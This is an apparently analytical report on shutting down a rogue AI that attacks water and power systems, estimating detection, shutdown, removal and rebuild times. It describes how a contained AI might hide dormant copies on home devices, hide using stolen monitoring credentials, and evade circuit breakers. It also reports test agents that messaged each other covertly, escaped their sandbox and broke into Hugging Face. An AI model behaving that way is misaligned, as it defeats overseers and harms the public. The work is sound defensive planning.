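Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked inside a plant with no internet connection. *CI Fortify* lists it as the first malware to target OT. It also lists Industroyer2, from 2022, which contained exact values for the Ukrainian substation it was meant to attack and was set to launch at a fixed time. Code like this needs no outside orders, so it could still run after a utility had isolated itself and the AI had lost its power.

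The information needed to write such code stays useful for a long time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles of operational technology cyber security* notes that a plant's network diagrams and device addresses are unlikely to change in five years and may stay the same for 20 or more. An AI that stole them could still use them years later.

Volt Typhoon is the best evidence that intruders can stay hidden for years. In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It did very little there, logged in with stolen passwords, used tools already on the machines and deleted some logs of its activity. CISA and its partners concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis.

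Volt Typhoon was still active two years later. Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, said "we will never find" some of the compromised sites in the US and other NATO countries, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Lee said several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but he expected that many water utilities never will.

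Only part of this evidence applies to an AI. The group spent the five years in office networks, and reaching OT from there takes a further step. CISA described one confirmed case of the group moving into a control system. At a power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the group went unnoticed for more than 300 days, but divisions between the utility's networks kept it out of the OT, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade publication's article. Dragos reported that in 2025 the group began interacting directly with devices connected to OT networks.

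People outside the victim's network also have to maintain Volt Typhoon's access regularly. At one organization, the group probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords current. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the group reached its victims through chains of hijacked routers and other devices. The group could build a new chain in less than two minutes, and sessions lasted about four hours on average.

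If a utility isolated its controls, these intruders and any AI that relied on stolen passwords would be locked out until it reconnected. CISA found that the group rarely uses malware once it is inside, so the group's record shows that intruders can go undetected for years, but not that they can leave behind code that works without them. Stuxnet is better evidence for such code, though its makers needed years to prepare for one target. An AI might have far less time before anyone tried to stop it, but it could prepare attacks on many plants at once.

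### Copies that wait for the power to return

Gruetzemacher describes how a dormant copy might come back. Before the shutdown, the AI splits its weights among many home devices and leaves a small program with the passwords to reach them. The program monitors news and messages for signs that officials are lifting the shutdown. When it finds them, it starts the model again across the devices, using a prompt the AI wrote in advance. The revived AI would probably be very slow, but it could learn from its failed attempt. Even without such a plan, some copies might restart by default when their servers do.

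A contained AI may therefore survive and even keep running, so Gruetzemacher wants it neutralized before officials lift the containment measures. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting them too early "essentially resets the clock" to the conditions before containment.

The public might start the second round in a worse position. Hospitals would have burned much of their diesel, crews would be tired, and officials might find it harder to win support for another shutdown. But defenders would know more about the AI and could have fixed some of the weaknesses it had used. Whether they would be better or worse off depends on how long they kept the containment in place and what they did with the time.

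Neutralization is especially difficult if the AI is still running, because it could try to deceive or persuade the technicians who come to delete it. Gruetzemacher thinks the AI tools Vermeer proposed for fighting a rogue AI would be more useful during neutralization than during containment, because these tools cannot immediately cut the rogue AI off from the power and networks it depends on.

### When the holding time ends

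Suppose crews in a town start running the pumps by hand on a Monday, and officials cut power to the AI's last known data center on Thursday. If premise 4 of the buy-time argument is true, the crews can stop after three days. But if the AI may have altered the pump controllers, the crews have to keep going until technicians have rebuilt and tested the controllers. If that takes another 12 days, the fallback has to last 15 days, and even an instant shutdown would have shortened that by only three days.

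The rebuild can sometimes start before the shutdown. If the plant was already isolated and had electricity and its own spare parts, technicians could start on Monday and finish in 12 days, whatever was happening at the data center. In blackout mode they would need generators to load and test the controllers, so a regional power cut could delay them.

Dormant copies can't reach an isolated pump, so a crew can go back to using its rebuilt controllers before anyone has found all the copies. However, the plant may have to stay off outside networks until someone has dealt with the copies or its defenses are good enough to keep them out.

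### How a rebuild works

Alongside its three-month isolation target, *CI Fortify* asks operators to be able to rebuild their vital OT completely. It considers this especially important in four situations:

- Malicious code acts before isolation or goes off after it.
- The isolation is not fully effective.
- The operator doubts that it has removed the intruder.
- The usual backups are missing, or the intruder may have tampered with them.

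A well-prepared AI might cause all four at once. The guidance calls for a rapid rebuild but gives no number of days, so operators have to work out how long their manual fallback would need to last.

A rebuild has roughly six steps:

1. **Decide what the service can manage without.** The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that a power plant might need only a generator, a controller and fuel. Crews could keep doing some of the other work by hand.
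2. **Choose a known-good backup.** A technician calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the stored copy and compares it with the one that staff recorded when they made it. If the two match, nobody has changed the copy since then.
3. **Replace or wipe the equipment.** Technicians install the firmware (a device's built-in software) first, because tampered firmware could interfere with anything they loaded afterward. They then add the settings and the control program.
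4. **Restore the most important systems first.** This usually means the safety systems, which stop equipment before it hurts someone, and then the controllers that run the main process.
5. **Test the controls against the real equipment.** A worker watches whether each valve moves as commanded and checks readings with a separate gauge, in case planted code is falsifying the data on the screen.
6. **Check the plant before reconnecting it.** Staff install the security updates they missed, change passwords and remove any connections they don't need.

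OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching materials on industrial security, advises making a full backup immediately before and after every change to a control program. For step 4, it puts operators' screens third, followed by the servers that record process data. The computers that engineers use to program the controllers come last, because a plant can run for a while without them. But technicians would need at least one clean laptop to load the controllers.

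Step 2 is the weakest. A matching hash shows that a backup hasn't changed since it was made, but the backup may have contained planted code from the start. If an intruder had been inside for five years, every backup from those years might contain the code. An older backup might be clean but lack the settings for pumps installed since then. The utility could instead install fresh software from the manufacturer and re-enter the settings from paper records, but this takes longer and works only if it has those records.

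Reinstalling software can also depend on the networks that are down. According to Crowell & Moring, CISA's version of the program tells operators to identify recovery procedures that rely on licensing servers, which check that a customer has paid. If those servers are unreachable, a technician with a clean backup and a new controller could still be unable to activate the software. CISA also recommends that operators practice replacing compromised systems, not just write plans for it. Neither recommendation is binding.

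During the rebuild, staff have to keep checking that the plant is still isolated. The July 2026 joint guide *CI Fortify* recommends inspecting the tables that network equipment uses to route traffic, and regularly testing whether a message can get through from outside. Otherwise an overlooked connection could let an attacker into the rebuilt controls.

### How long large recoveries have taken

The shipping company Maersk rebuilt most of its computers unusually quickly. On June 27, 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread through its network from infected accounting software. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Some staff worked for nearly two months to finish the rebuild.

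Maersk was also lucky with its backups. NotPetya wiped all but one of the company's roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold user accounts and control who can log in. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived. Staff flew a copy of its data to England and used it to rebuild the others.

Maersk's ten days are probably a low estimate for a utility recovering from a rogue AI. Office PCs can share one standard installation, but each pump station may have its own settings. Maersk could also buy new computers and fly people around the world. NotPetya made its damage obvious, so staff could wipe everything without first finding out what an intruder had secretly changed.

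The Salt Typhoon intrusions show how long removal can take when the intruders stay hidden. This China-linked group broke into several American phone companies and gained access to customer records and phones used by a presidential campaign. US officials began investigating in late spring 2024. In December, they said the group was still in the networks and they did not yet know the full extent of the intrusions, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

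The companies later said they had removed the group or contained the incident, but officials insisted the group remained active in US networks. CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* gives several reasons why the phone companies may never fully remove it. Their networks combine old and new equipment from many mergers, and a proper search of even one company would involve examining tens of thousands of machines. Intruders who lose one way in can often use another. The number of internet-exposed devices of the kinds the group reportedly targets fell by only 25 percent between October 2024 and April 2025.

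| Incident | What people had to restore or remove | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, 2026 | Controls at one water plant | About two hours or less |
| Maersk, 2017 | 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs | 10 days for most; nearly two months to finish |
| Ukraine, 2015–16 | Ruined converters at substations | More than two months |
| Ireland, 2021 | Nearly all of the health service's software | About four months |
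| Salt Typhoon, from 2024 | Hidden intruders in several phone networks | At least six months, with no agreed end |

Salt Typhoon may exaggerate the difficulty, because the companies had to keep their customers connected throughout and the intruders could return from outside. A utility that isolated itself and replaced its controllers would face neither problem. But the difficulty may be greater than the other cases suggest, since each of those organizations could get help from a country or a world that was otherwise working normally.

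### Reconnecting in stages

If essential services returned in stages, perhaps only a few would need the longest fallback. This is a good answer to the problem of manual labor. A waterworks with rebuilt controllers can run its pumps automatically while staying off outside networks, and most of its crew can return to normal shifts. It could then wait months to reconnect with much less strain. Meanwhile, a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction, might let it report tank levels to its head office, though the joint guide warns that a badly installed one can disrupt operations.

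The reply is weaker if every utility needs a rebuild, because some would wait much longer than others. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and about 9 percent of them serve nearly 80 percent of the people on such systems. Suppose 1,000 teams of technicians could each rebuild one system a week, starting with the largest. They would finish the largest 4,500 in four and a half weeks, but the last small system would wait almost a year.

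So the utilities serving most people could have normal controls back within weeks, while those in tens of thousands of small towns kept running by hand for much longer. Many of those towns have simple equipment that is relatively easy to run by hand, but they may have only one or two operators, as in Cavendish. Staging therefore reduces the number of people who depend on a long fallback much more than the number of utilities that need one.

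The order of reconnection would also have to account for the links between utilities. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a connection to a 5-megawatt solar farm is as critical a way into a grid company's controls as a connection to a 2,000-megawatt power station. A big power company that reconnected to a small, infected neighbor could reinfect the systems it had just rebuilt.

The joint guide sets out stages for disconnecting but not for reconnecting. An operator could try reversing the five steps, which would restore links to other utilities first and remote workers' access last. Before each step, the operator would want to know that the party at the other end had also rebuilt its systems.

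Reconnecting a few services first would give the others some warning. If one of them came under attack, the rest could stay isolated. But this only catches code that acts early. An AI could program its planted code or dormant copies to wait until most of the country was back online.

### What could show that no copy remains

No search could cover every computer, phone and storage drive in the world, and an AI could encrypt its weights or split them into pieces that looked like ordinary files. Even when a search is limited to known companies, it can remain disputed whether the intruders are gone. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, phone companies have failed to prove that the Salt Typhoon hackers are out of their networks. Experts told CyberScoop that the companies' statements describe one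 moment and don't rule out a later return.

A long quiet period is some evidence that no copy survives, but its strength depends on how likely a surviving copy would be to reveal itself. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that a copy remains, and that a remaining copy would have a 10 percent chance of being noticed each month. After a year without a sign, the probability that one remains falls to about 22 percent. If the chance of noticing it were only 1 percent a month, it would still be about 47 percent. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI would probably stay hidden, which would make it very tempting to restore everything too soon.

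Indefinite containment, the only remedy Gruetzemacher considers certain, doesn't depend on finding every copy. Replacing the network and computing equipment could give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's existence.

Much smaller replacement programs have been difficult. The United States has spent billions of dollars removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its phone networks. The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks* reports that Marc Rogers, a telecom security expert, compared a wider program to "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one." Replacing the world's computers would also require chip factories, whose own controllers would need rebuilding. The new machines would then have to be kept apart from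 any old ones that might be infected.

It is much easier to show that one plant is clean than to show that no copy of the AI survives anywhere. The plant's staff can list every controller, replace or rebuild each one, and watch what the pumps and valves do. They still can't be certain, because the manufacturer's software might contain planted code or the AI might have recruited someone on the staff. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that after an intruder has been in an OT network, there is "no timely large-scale method to verify" that the network is safe again. But the staff can decide to trust their own pumps based on these checks without knowing whether a copy survives elsewhere, provided that the plant stays isolated or can withstand an attack from that copy.

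## How fast people can detect, decide and act

Even after an instant shutdown, crews might have to work by hand for weeks while technicians rebuilt the controllers. A real shutdown would also take time, because people would have to detect the attack, work out who or what was responsible (attribution), decide what to do and carry it out. If the AI's machines are in several countries, governments may also have to agree on a plan. Nobody has yet had to do this against an AI attacking essential services, so the evidence comes from smaller AI incidents, exercises and other emergencies.

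### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into software. The AI agents taking the test had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. They learned to leave messages for one another there, found flaws that let them reach the internet, and went looking for the test's answers. The search led them to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

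| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the forbidden access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the test, but on-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop |
| July 5–7 | After Artifactory crashes, staff find that it has an intruder, rebuild it and resume the tests |
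| July 8–9 | Agents get back onto the internet through other flaws |
| July 11–13 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and take passwords, private data and code |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
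| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 29 | Staff shut down a version of the model that they had overlooked |

About 54 days passed between the first observation and the order to stop. For much of that time OpenAI had warnings but misjudged them. The staff who responded on June 27 correctly traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network. The test was meant to involve hacking, so the activity probably didn't look alarming. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

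Attribution was also slow. Although OpenAI had the agents' records, it took nine days from the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server to realize that its own models might be responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. The agents had meanwhile carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds.

On July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI trying to avoid a shutdown might use such credentials to hide from the people looking for it. OpenAI did not find and stop the last version of the model until July 29, even though it owned the model, had working phones and needed nobody's permission.

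In June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under OpenAI's newer rule, pausing is the default unless staff can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, so the pause should come within about an hour of the finding, plus up to 35 seconds for the stop itself. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

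### Activity that nobody notices

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police site. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the tip. The authorities put the delay at two months and called it "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

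The police hadn't noticed either. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world effects of this and similar cases as minimal. Because no detective read the tip, people had little reason to investigate, so the case is weak evidence of how fast they would notice a city losing its water.

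Anthropic also took about seven months to find a more serious incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of Claude getting into other organizations' systems without permission. The search missed a batch of records, and in August the company found a fourth case in them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

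An open attack on essential services would be much easier to detect. In Ukraine in 2015, operators watched their cursors open the breakers, and in Braham the pump stopped. The Anthropic cases are a better guide to how long an AI might prepare without anyone noticing. If an AI started with one escaped copy and the number doubled every week, there would be about 3,000 copies after 81 days. Slow discovery would therefore make the shutdown harder, even if people responded quickly once the attack began.

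### Attribution in RAND's exercises

A water crew can switch to manual operation without knowing who attacked it, but a government needs to know more before choosing between cutting off a data center and threatening another country.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND began in spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour simulation of a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. The 50 participants included current and former officials as well as analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

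The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had by then spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In the first turn, the players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

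- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI.** They would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation. A wrong guess could waste time, and a military threat based on it might make China less willing to help when the truth came out.

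The players did find some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs they also wanted a way to shut down selected equipment instead of everything at once, but they doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to take it offline safely.

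In the second turn, players in every run wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and an existing back channel to China. In one run they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they would need a separate, trusted way to talk. Two groups couldn't agree on what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

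RAND wrote the week between turns into the scenario, so it isn't evidence that attribution takes a week. The players could not investigate faster or fail altogether. They also had two hours around a table, without the exhaustion, missing colleagues and broken phones of a real emergency. The exercises are still useful for showing what experienced people would want to know before acting.

The time it takes to attribute a real incident varies widely. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, the Spanish grid operator said within about a day that it had found no sign of a cyberattack. The government's investigation reached the same conclusion 50 days after the blackout. Officials can act on a provisional answer, but it might change.

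### Reluctance to stop something valuable

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back, argues that people would wait too long to shut one down. Shutting down a widely used AI would immediately hurt its owners, staff and customers. The people the shutdown protected might never know they had been in danger, and if it worked, critics could say it had been unnecessary. Each delay might seem reasonable by itself, because another day of investigation could settle whether a shutdown was needed.

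The essay compares this with Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the mayor of New Orleans waited until the day before the storm to order everyone to leave. More than 70,000 people didn't get out. The Future of Life Institute warns that an AI could add to the delay by persuading its overseers not to act.

A reader of the essay objected to its main example, arguing that OpenAI's board lost because it never gave a convincing reason for dismissing Altman, and that a shutdown with a good reason would have more support. This seems right for an AI already causing blackouts. It is less reassuring when the evidence is a few odd log entries, which is roughly what OpenAI had in May 2026.

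OpenAI's later behavior also counts against the idea that companies will never stop. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. But it did so after the break-in, and its existing products stayed available. Pausing the next model is easier than switching off one that hospitals and banks use every day.

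Governments have sometimes made drastic decisions very quickly. On September 11, 2001, about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, US aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft in the country's airspace to land, even though they didn't know who the attackers were or how many more planes were in danger. About 4,500 aircraft landed, and the sky was almost clear two and a half hours later. The harm was already visible, which overcame officials' reluctance to act, and they had working radios, clear authority and pilots who wanted to obey. Officials ordering AI companies to carry out a shutdown might have none of these conditions.

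### Who could order a shutdown

An official who is willing to act may lack the legal power to do so. The emergency powers that might apply differ between the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

In the United States, CISA would coordinate the civilian response to a major cyberattack, but it has no clear power to direct other parts of the government, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. Private companies own most critical infrastructure, and they don't have to cooperate unless certain regulations, contracts or emergency powers require it.

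Two of those emergency powers could help. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power companies to take emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time once the president declares a grid security emergency. The measures must protect or restore the reliability of important parts of the grid, which would fit an AI attacking power stations better than one attacking hospitals. The Communications Act lets the president close telephone and data networks during a war or threat of war. It's unclear whether an attack by an AI that no country controls would count as either, and a company could challenge the order in court.

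IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. Better security might prevent an escape, but officials would still need authority to switch off an AI that had escaped.

The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage, including by disrupting energy, water or communications. The regulations can ban activities and allow officials to seize or destroy property, so they could probably apply to a data center. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. Ministers also have to show that existing laws might not be enough. They have never used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic,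 so they might be using them for the first time against a threat that few of them understand.

**European Union.** The EU's power to order a model off the market is little help before release, because its AI Act generally doesn't cover pre-release research and testing. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research version that OpenAI never intended to release. National governments, not the EU, would have to use emergency powers over electricity companies and phone networks, so an AI running in five member states could require five legal decisions.

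Even when it is unclear who can order a shutdown, owners can switch off their own machines, and many would probably do so if a government asked during a disaster. But a utility manager who might be personally blamed for cutting off a customer would want a written order, and lawyers may need hours or days to decide who can sign it.

### Reaching other companies and other countries

The shutdown order then has to reach everyone who runs a copy. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives the example of an OpenAI engineer who finds GPT-4 trying to escape. The engineer would have had to stop several services in many data centers, and Microsoft was running its own versions. The campaign group ControlAI says in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that an engineer who noticed a serious problem in another company's AI might need hours or days to get it stopped.

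Staff can also undo a shutdown by mistake. In 2016 Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch because users had taught it to write offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing.

There is little direct evidence of how long governments would take to agree on a joint shutdown. NATO's response to the September 11 attacks is a favorable comparison, because its members already had a treaty and permanent offices in one building. On September 12, 2001, a day after the attacks, they agreed to invoke their promise of mutual defense for the first time. But the decision depended on showing that the attack had come from abroad, which they didn't confirm until October 2, 20 days later.

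Rival governments would probably find it harder to reach each other quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, one of the Soviet leader's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be ready to read, and the two countries set up a direct link the following year. But a direct link doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

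A country can take many useful steps without foreign agreement. It can immediately cut off its own data centers and isolate its own waterworks. It needs help from other countries to stop copies of the AI on foreign machines and to shut down the internet widely, because a wide shutdown would depend on backbone companies in several countries.

### Responding without phones

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows how quickly people can lose the means to coordinate. Cloudflare compared internet traffic in both countries with the previous week's levels.

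| Time in Spain | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses. Internet traffic immediately falls by about 60% in Spain and 50% in Portugal |
| 12:44 | A power line from France into Spain is working again |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco is working again |
| About 17:30 | Internet traffic is down by about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal |
| About 18:00 | Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, first addresses the country |
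| 18:36 | Power flows between Spain and Portugal again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is back |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is back |

The first connections to drop were mostly in homes and offices, where routers stopped as soon as the power did. Many people could still use their phones, but over the next few hours the batteries at phone masts ran down and mobile service disappeared in more places. Portugal's emergency radio network, which police and firefighters use, also had failures. Many people got their news from car or battery-powered radios.

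Officials would have had their best chance to make calls in the first hour or two. In an AI attack, they might spend that time working out what was happening, and by the time they decided to act, many of the people they needed would be out of reach.

The grid operators managed much better than the public and were getting power from abroad within minutes. European rules require grid operators, and the distributors and power stations they need for a restart, to have voice links that work for at least 24 hours without outside electricity. The operators also had restart plans and knew their counterparts abroad. Companies running AI data centers have no comparable network linking them to one another, the police and the government.

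Instructions would take much longer to give with only radio or satellite links. If officials had to call 40 data centers for 10 minutes each, they could finish in 40 minutes with ten working phone lines, but would need 6 hours and 40 minutes on one shared radio channel. The delay would grow if staff at each site had to verify the order or ask questions.

CSIS recommends a physical operations center where CISA, the FBI, the military, the Department of Energy and other agencies could work together when digital communications are poor. Sharing a building would remove the need for many of the calls between agencies. The center would still need links to the private companies that run most of the equipment, and people would have to reach the building.

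Shutting down the internet, like a blackout, could cut off communications, because many phone calls and office systems now depend on internet connections. Officials should therefore tell data centers, utilities and foreign governments what to do before cutting the networks, even though this might warn the AI.

### Deciding in advance

Supporters of a short fallback can reply that most of these delays are avoidable. Preparation would shorten some steps much more than others.

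| Step | A fast case | A slow case | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Almost at once, when a pump stops or the lights go out | About seven months (Anthropic's January incident) | Automatic monitoring |
| Attribution | About a day, provisionally (Spain, 2025) | 50 days for the official finding (Spain, 2025) | Responses that suit any attacker |
| Decision | About an hour (US airspace, 2001) | 22 days after the June alert (OpenAI, 2026) | Orders authorized in advance |
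| Execution | About two and a half hours (US airspace, 2001) | Ten days to find the last version (OpenAI, 2026) | Circuit breakers, radios and practice |
| International agreement | One day in principle (NATO, 2001) | 20 more days to confirm it (NATO, 2001) | Back channels and joint plans |

An order authorized in advance specifies what a named official should do when certain things happen. For example, a law could let a grid controller disconnect a data center for 24 hours if its owner reported a loss of control, after which a minister would have to renew the order. The essay on shutting down AI cites the range safety officer, who can destroy a rocket that goes off course without first asking the people who paid for it. The actions that RAND's players favored regardless of who the attacker was would be good candidates for such orders, because officials could take them before the attacker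 had been identified.

Rockets are an easier case, though, because the officer can compare the rocket's path with a line on a map. Nobody has an equally clear line for an AI, and an AI with information about the criteria could try to stay just within them.

Automatic circuit breakers act without waiting for a human decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that the company now runs during its tests. When a monitor detects a model trying to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, the breaker blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's planned automated shutdown would also act without a human decision.

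Breakers work only if the monitor detects the danger. Axios describes a test of an earlier Anthropic monitoring system against 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times. The system caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. A breaker based on that system would often have failed to trip, though ordinary misbehavior might be easier to catch, since Anthropic designed these attacks for the test.

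A more sensitive monitor would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million AI sessions a day, one of which is dangerous. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000, staff will get about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take about 33 hours of work a day, and tired staff might begin to dismiss alarms without looking properly. If the monitor stopped flagged sessions automatically, it would interrupt about 100 harmless ones a day.

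False alarms may be acceptable when a breaker pauses a research task, but they do more harm when it protects a power supply or a network. In the Iberian blackout, power stations disconnected themselves as the voltage rose, which protected their equipment but deepened the collapse. China's stock exchanges introduced an automatic trading halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before it tripped. An AI might similarly speed up its attack as it got close to tripping a breaker. It could also trip the breakers on purpose, if the shutdown would hurt people more than it hurt the AI.

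People also need to be able to reverse a false alarm quickly. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents that a ballistic missile was on its way. Staff knew within minutes that the warning was false, but they had no cancellation message ready and sent the correction 38 minutes after the warning. A plan for disconnecting data centers should include a tested procedure for reconnecting them.

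Practice would reveal such gaps. CISA already holds a national cyber exercise called Cyber Storm every two years, and CSIS wants more infrastructure companies to take part. A tabletop exercise can show that two agencies each expect the other to give the order, but testing the breakers requires real interruptions. If a data center disconnected for an hour every three months, it would lose about 0.05 percent of its operating time, plus the time staff needed to restart it. The operators could also learn which customers had no backup.

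Backup radios are cheap by comparison, and CISA already coordinates a network of high-frequency radio stations for emergencies. They need power, trained users and regular tests. Printed codes would let staff check who was calling. Radios would make little difference to detection or attribution, but in a phone outage they could keep a one-hour decision from taking a day.

The case for acting automatically or early depends on the cost of being wrong. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a shutdown would prevent and *C* the cost of the shutdown, acting is worthwhile on average when:

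*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose disconnecting one data center costs $10 million and could prevent $1 billion in damage. A chance of just over 1 percent of preventing that damage would justify the cost, so officials could reasonably authorize the disconnection in advance and accept many false alarms. Cutting the global internet might cost $13 billion or more a day. At a 1 percent chance, a one-day cut would have to prevent at least $1.3 trillion in damage to be justified. Officials would probably want much stronger evidence before ordering it, and gathering that evidence could take days while the AI kept spreading and crews kept working by hand.

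## Working out how long a fallback must hold

Adding the delays in stopping an AI to the time people need to remove it and repair its damage gives the required holding time, *T*:

*T* = *A* + *D* + *X* + *N* + *R*

Here *A* is attribution, *D* the decision, *X* the execution of the shutdown, *N* neutralization, and *R* restoration (rebuilding and testing the controls). A fallback is good enough if its endurance, *E*, is longer than *T*.

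The time a fallback must hold starts when a service switches to manual operation. If an AI prepared unnoticed for seven months while the pumps ran normally, those months would not count, but they could still lengthen the later steps by giving the AI time to spread and plant code.

### Three cases

The table gives illustrative estimates of how many days each step takes, with a middle estimate in parentheses. A zero means less than a day.

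| Step | AI confined to known data centers | AI on rented and hacked machines | Entrenched AI with dormant copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0–9 (1) | 1–9 (3) | 1–9 (3) |
| Decision | 0–22 (1) | 1–22 (3) | 1–22 (3) |
| Execution | 0–10 (1) | 2–30 (10) | 2–30 (10) |
| Neutralization | 1–7 (2) | 37–180 (74) | No end date |
| Restoration | 0–14 (5) | 10–60 (30) | 10–60 (30) |
| **Sum of middle estimates** | **10** | **120** | **46, plus neutralization** |

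**Known data centers.** The fallback has to last days, or a few weeks if several steps go badly. The slowest figures for the first three steps come from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, when the company had working phones but less reason to hurry. Neutralization is short because staff know which drives to wipe. The restoration estimate assumes the AI had little time to plant code, so technicians could check most controllers instead of rebuilding them.

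**Rented and hacked machines.** The fallback has to last months, and neutralization takes up most of that time. In the earlier example, clearing 10,000 copies that would otherwise double weekly takes 37 days with a large initial cut and 74 days without one. The upper figure of 180 days is based on the Salt Typhoon intrusions, which were still going on after six months. The 30 days for restoration is roughly how long 1,000 teams would take to rebuild the 4,500 largest American water systems.

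Nobody can search every storage drive in the world for dormant copies of the AI, so officials could never declare neutralization finished. The other four steps still take about 46 days.

### Allowing for uncertainty

Suppose a water utility thinks it could run by hand for 30 days and expects to need only 10. Either estimate could be badly wrong, so it is more useful to estimate the probability that the utility can run by hand for longer than it needs to.

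Assume that each true value has a 90 percent chance of lying between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If the two errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), the probability is:

*P*(*E* > *T*) = Φ(1.06 × ln(*e*/*t*))

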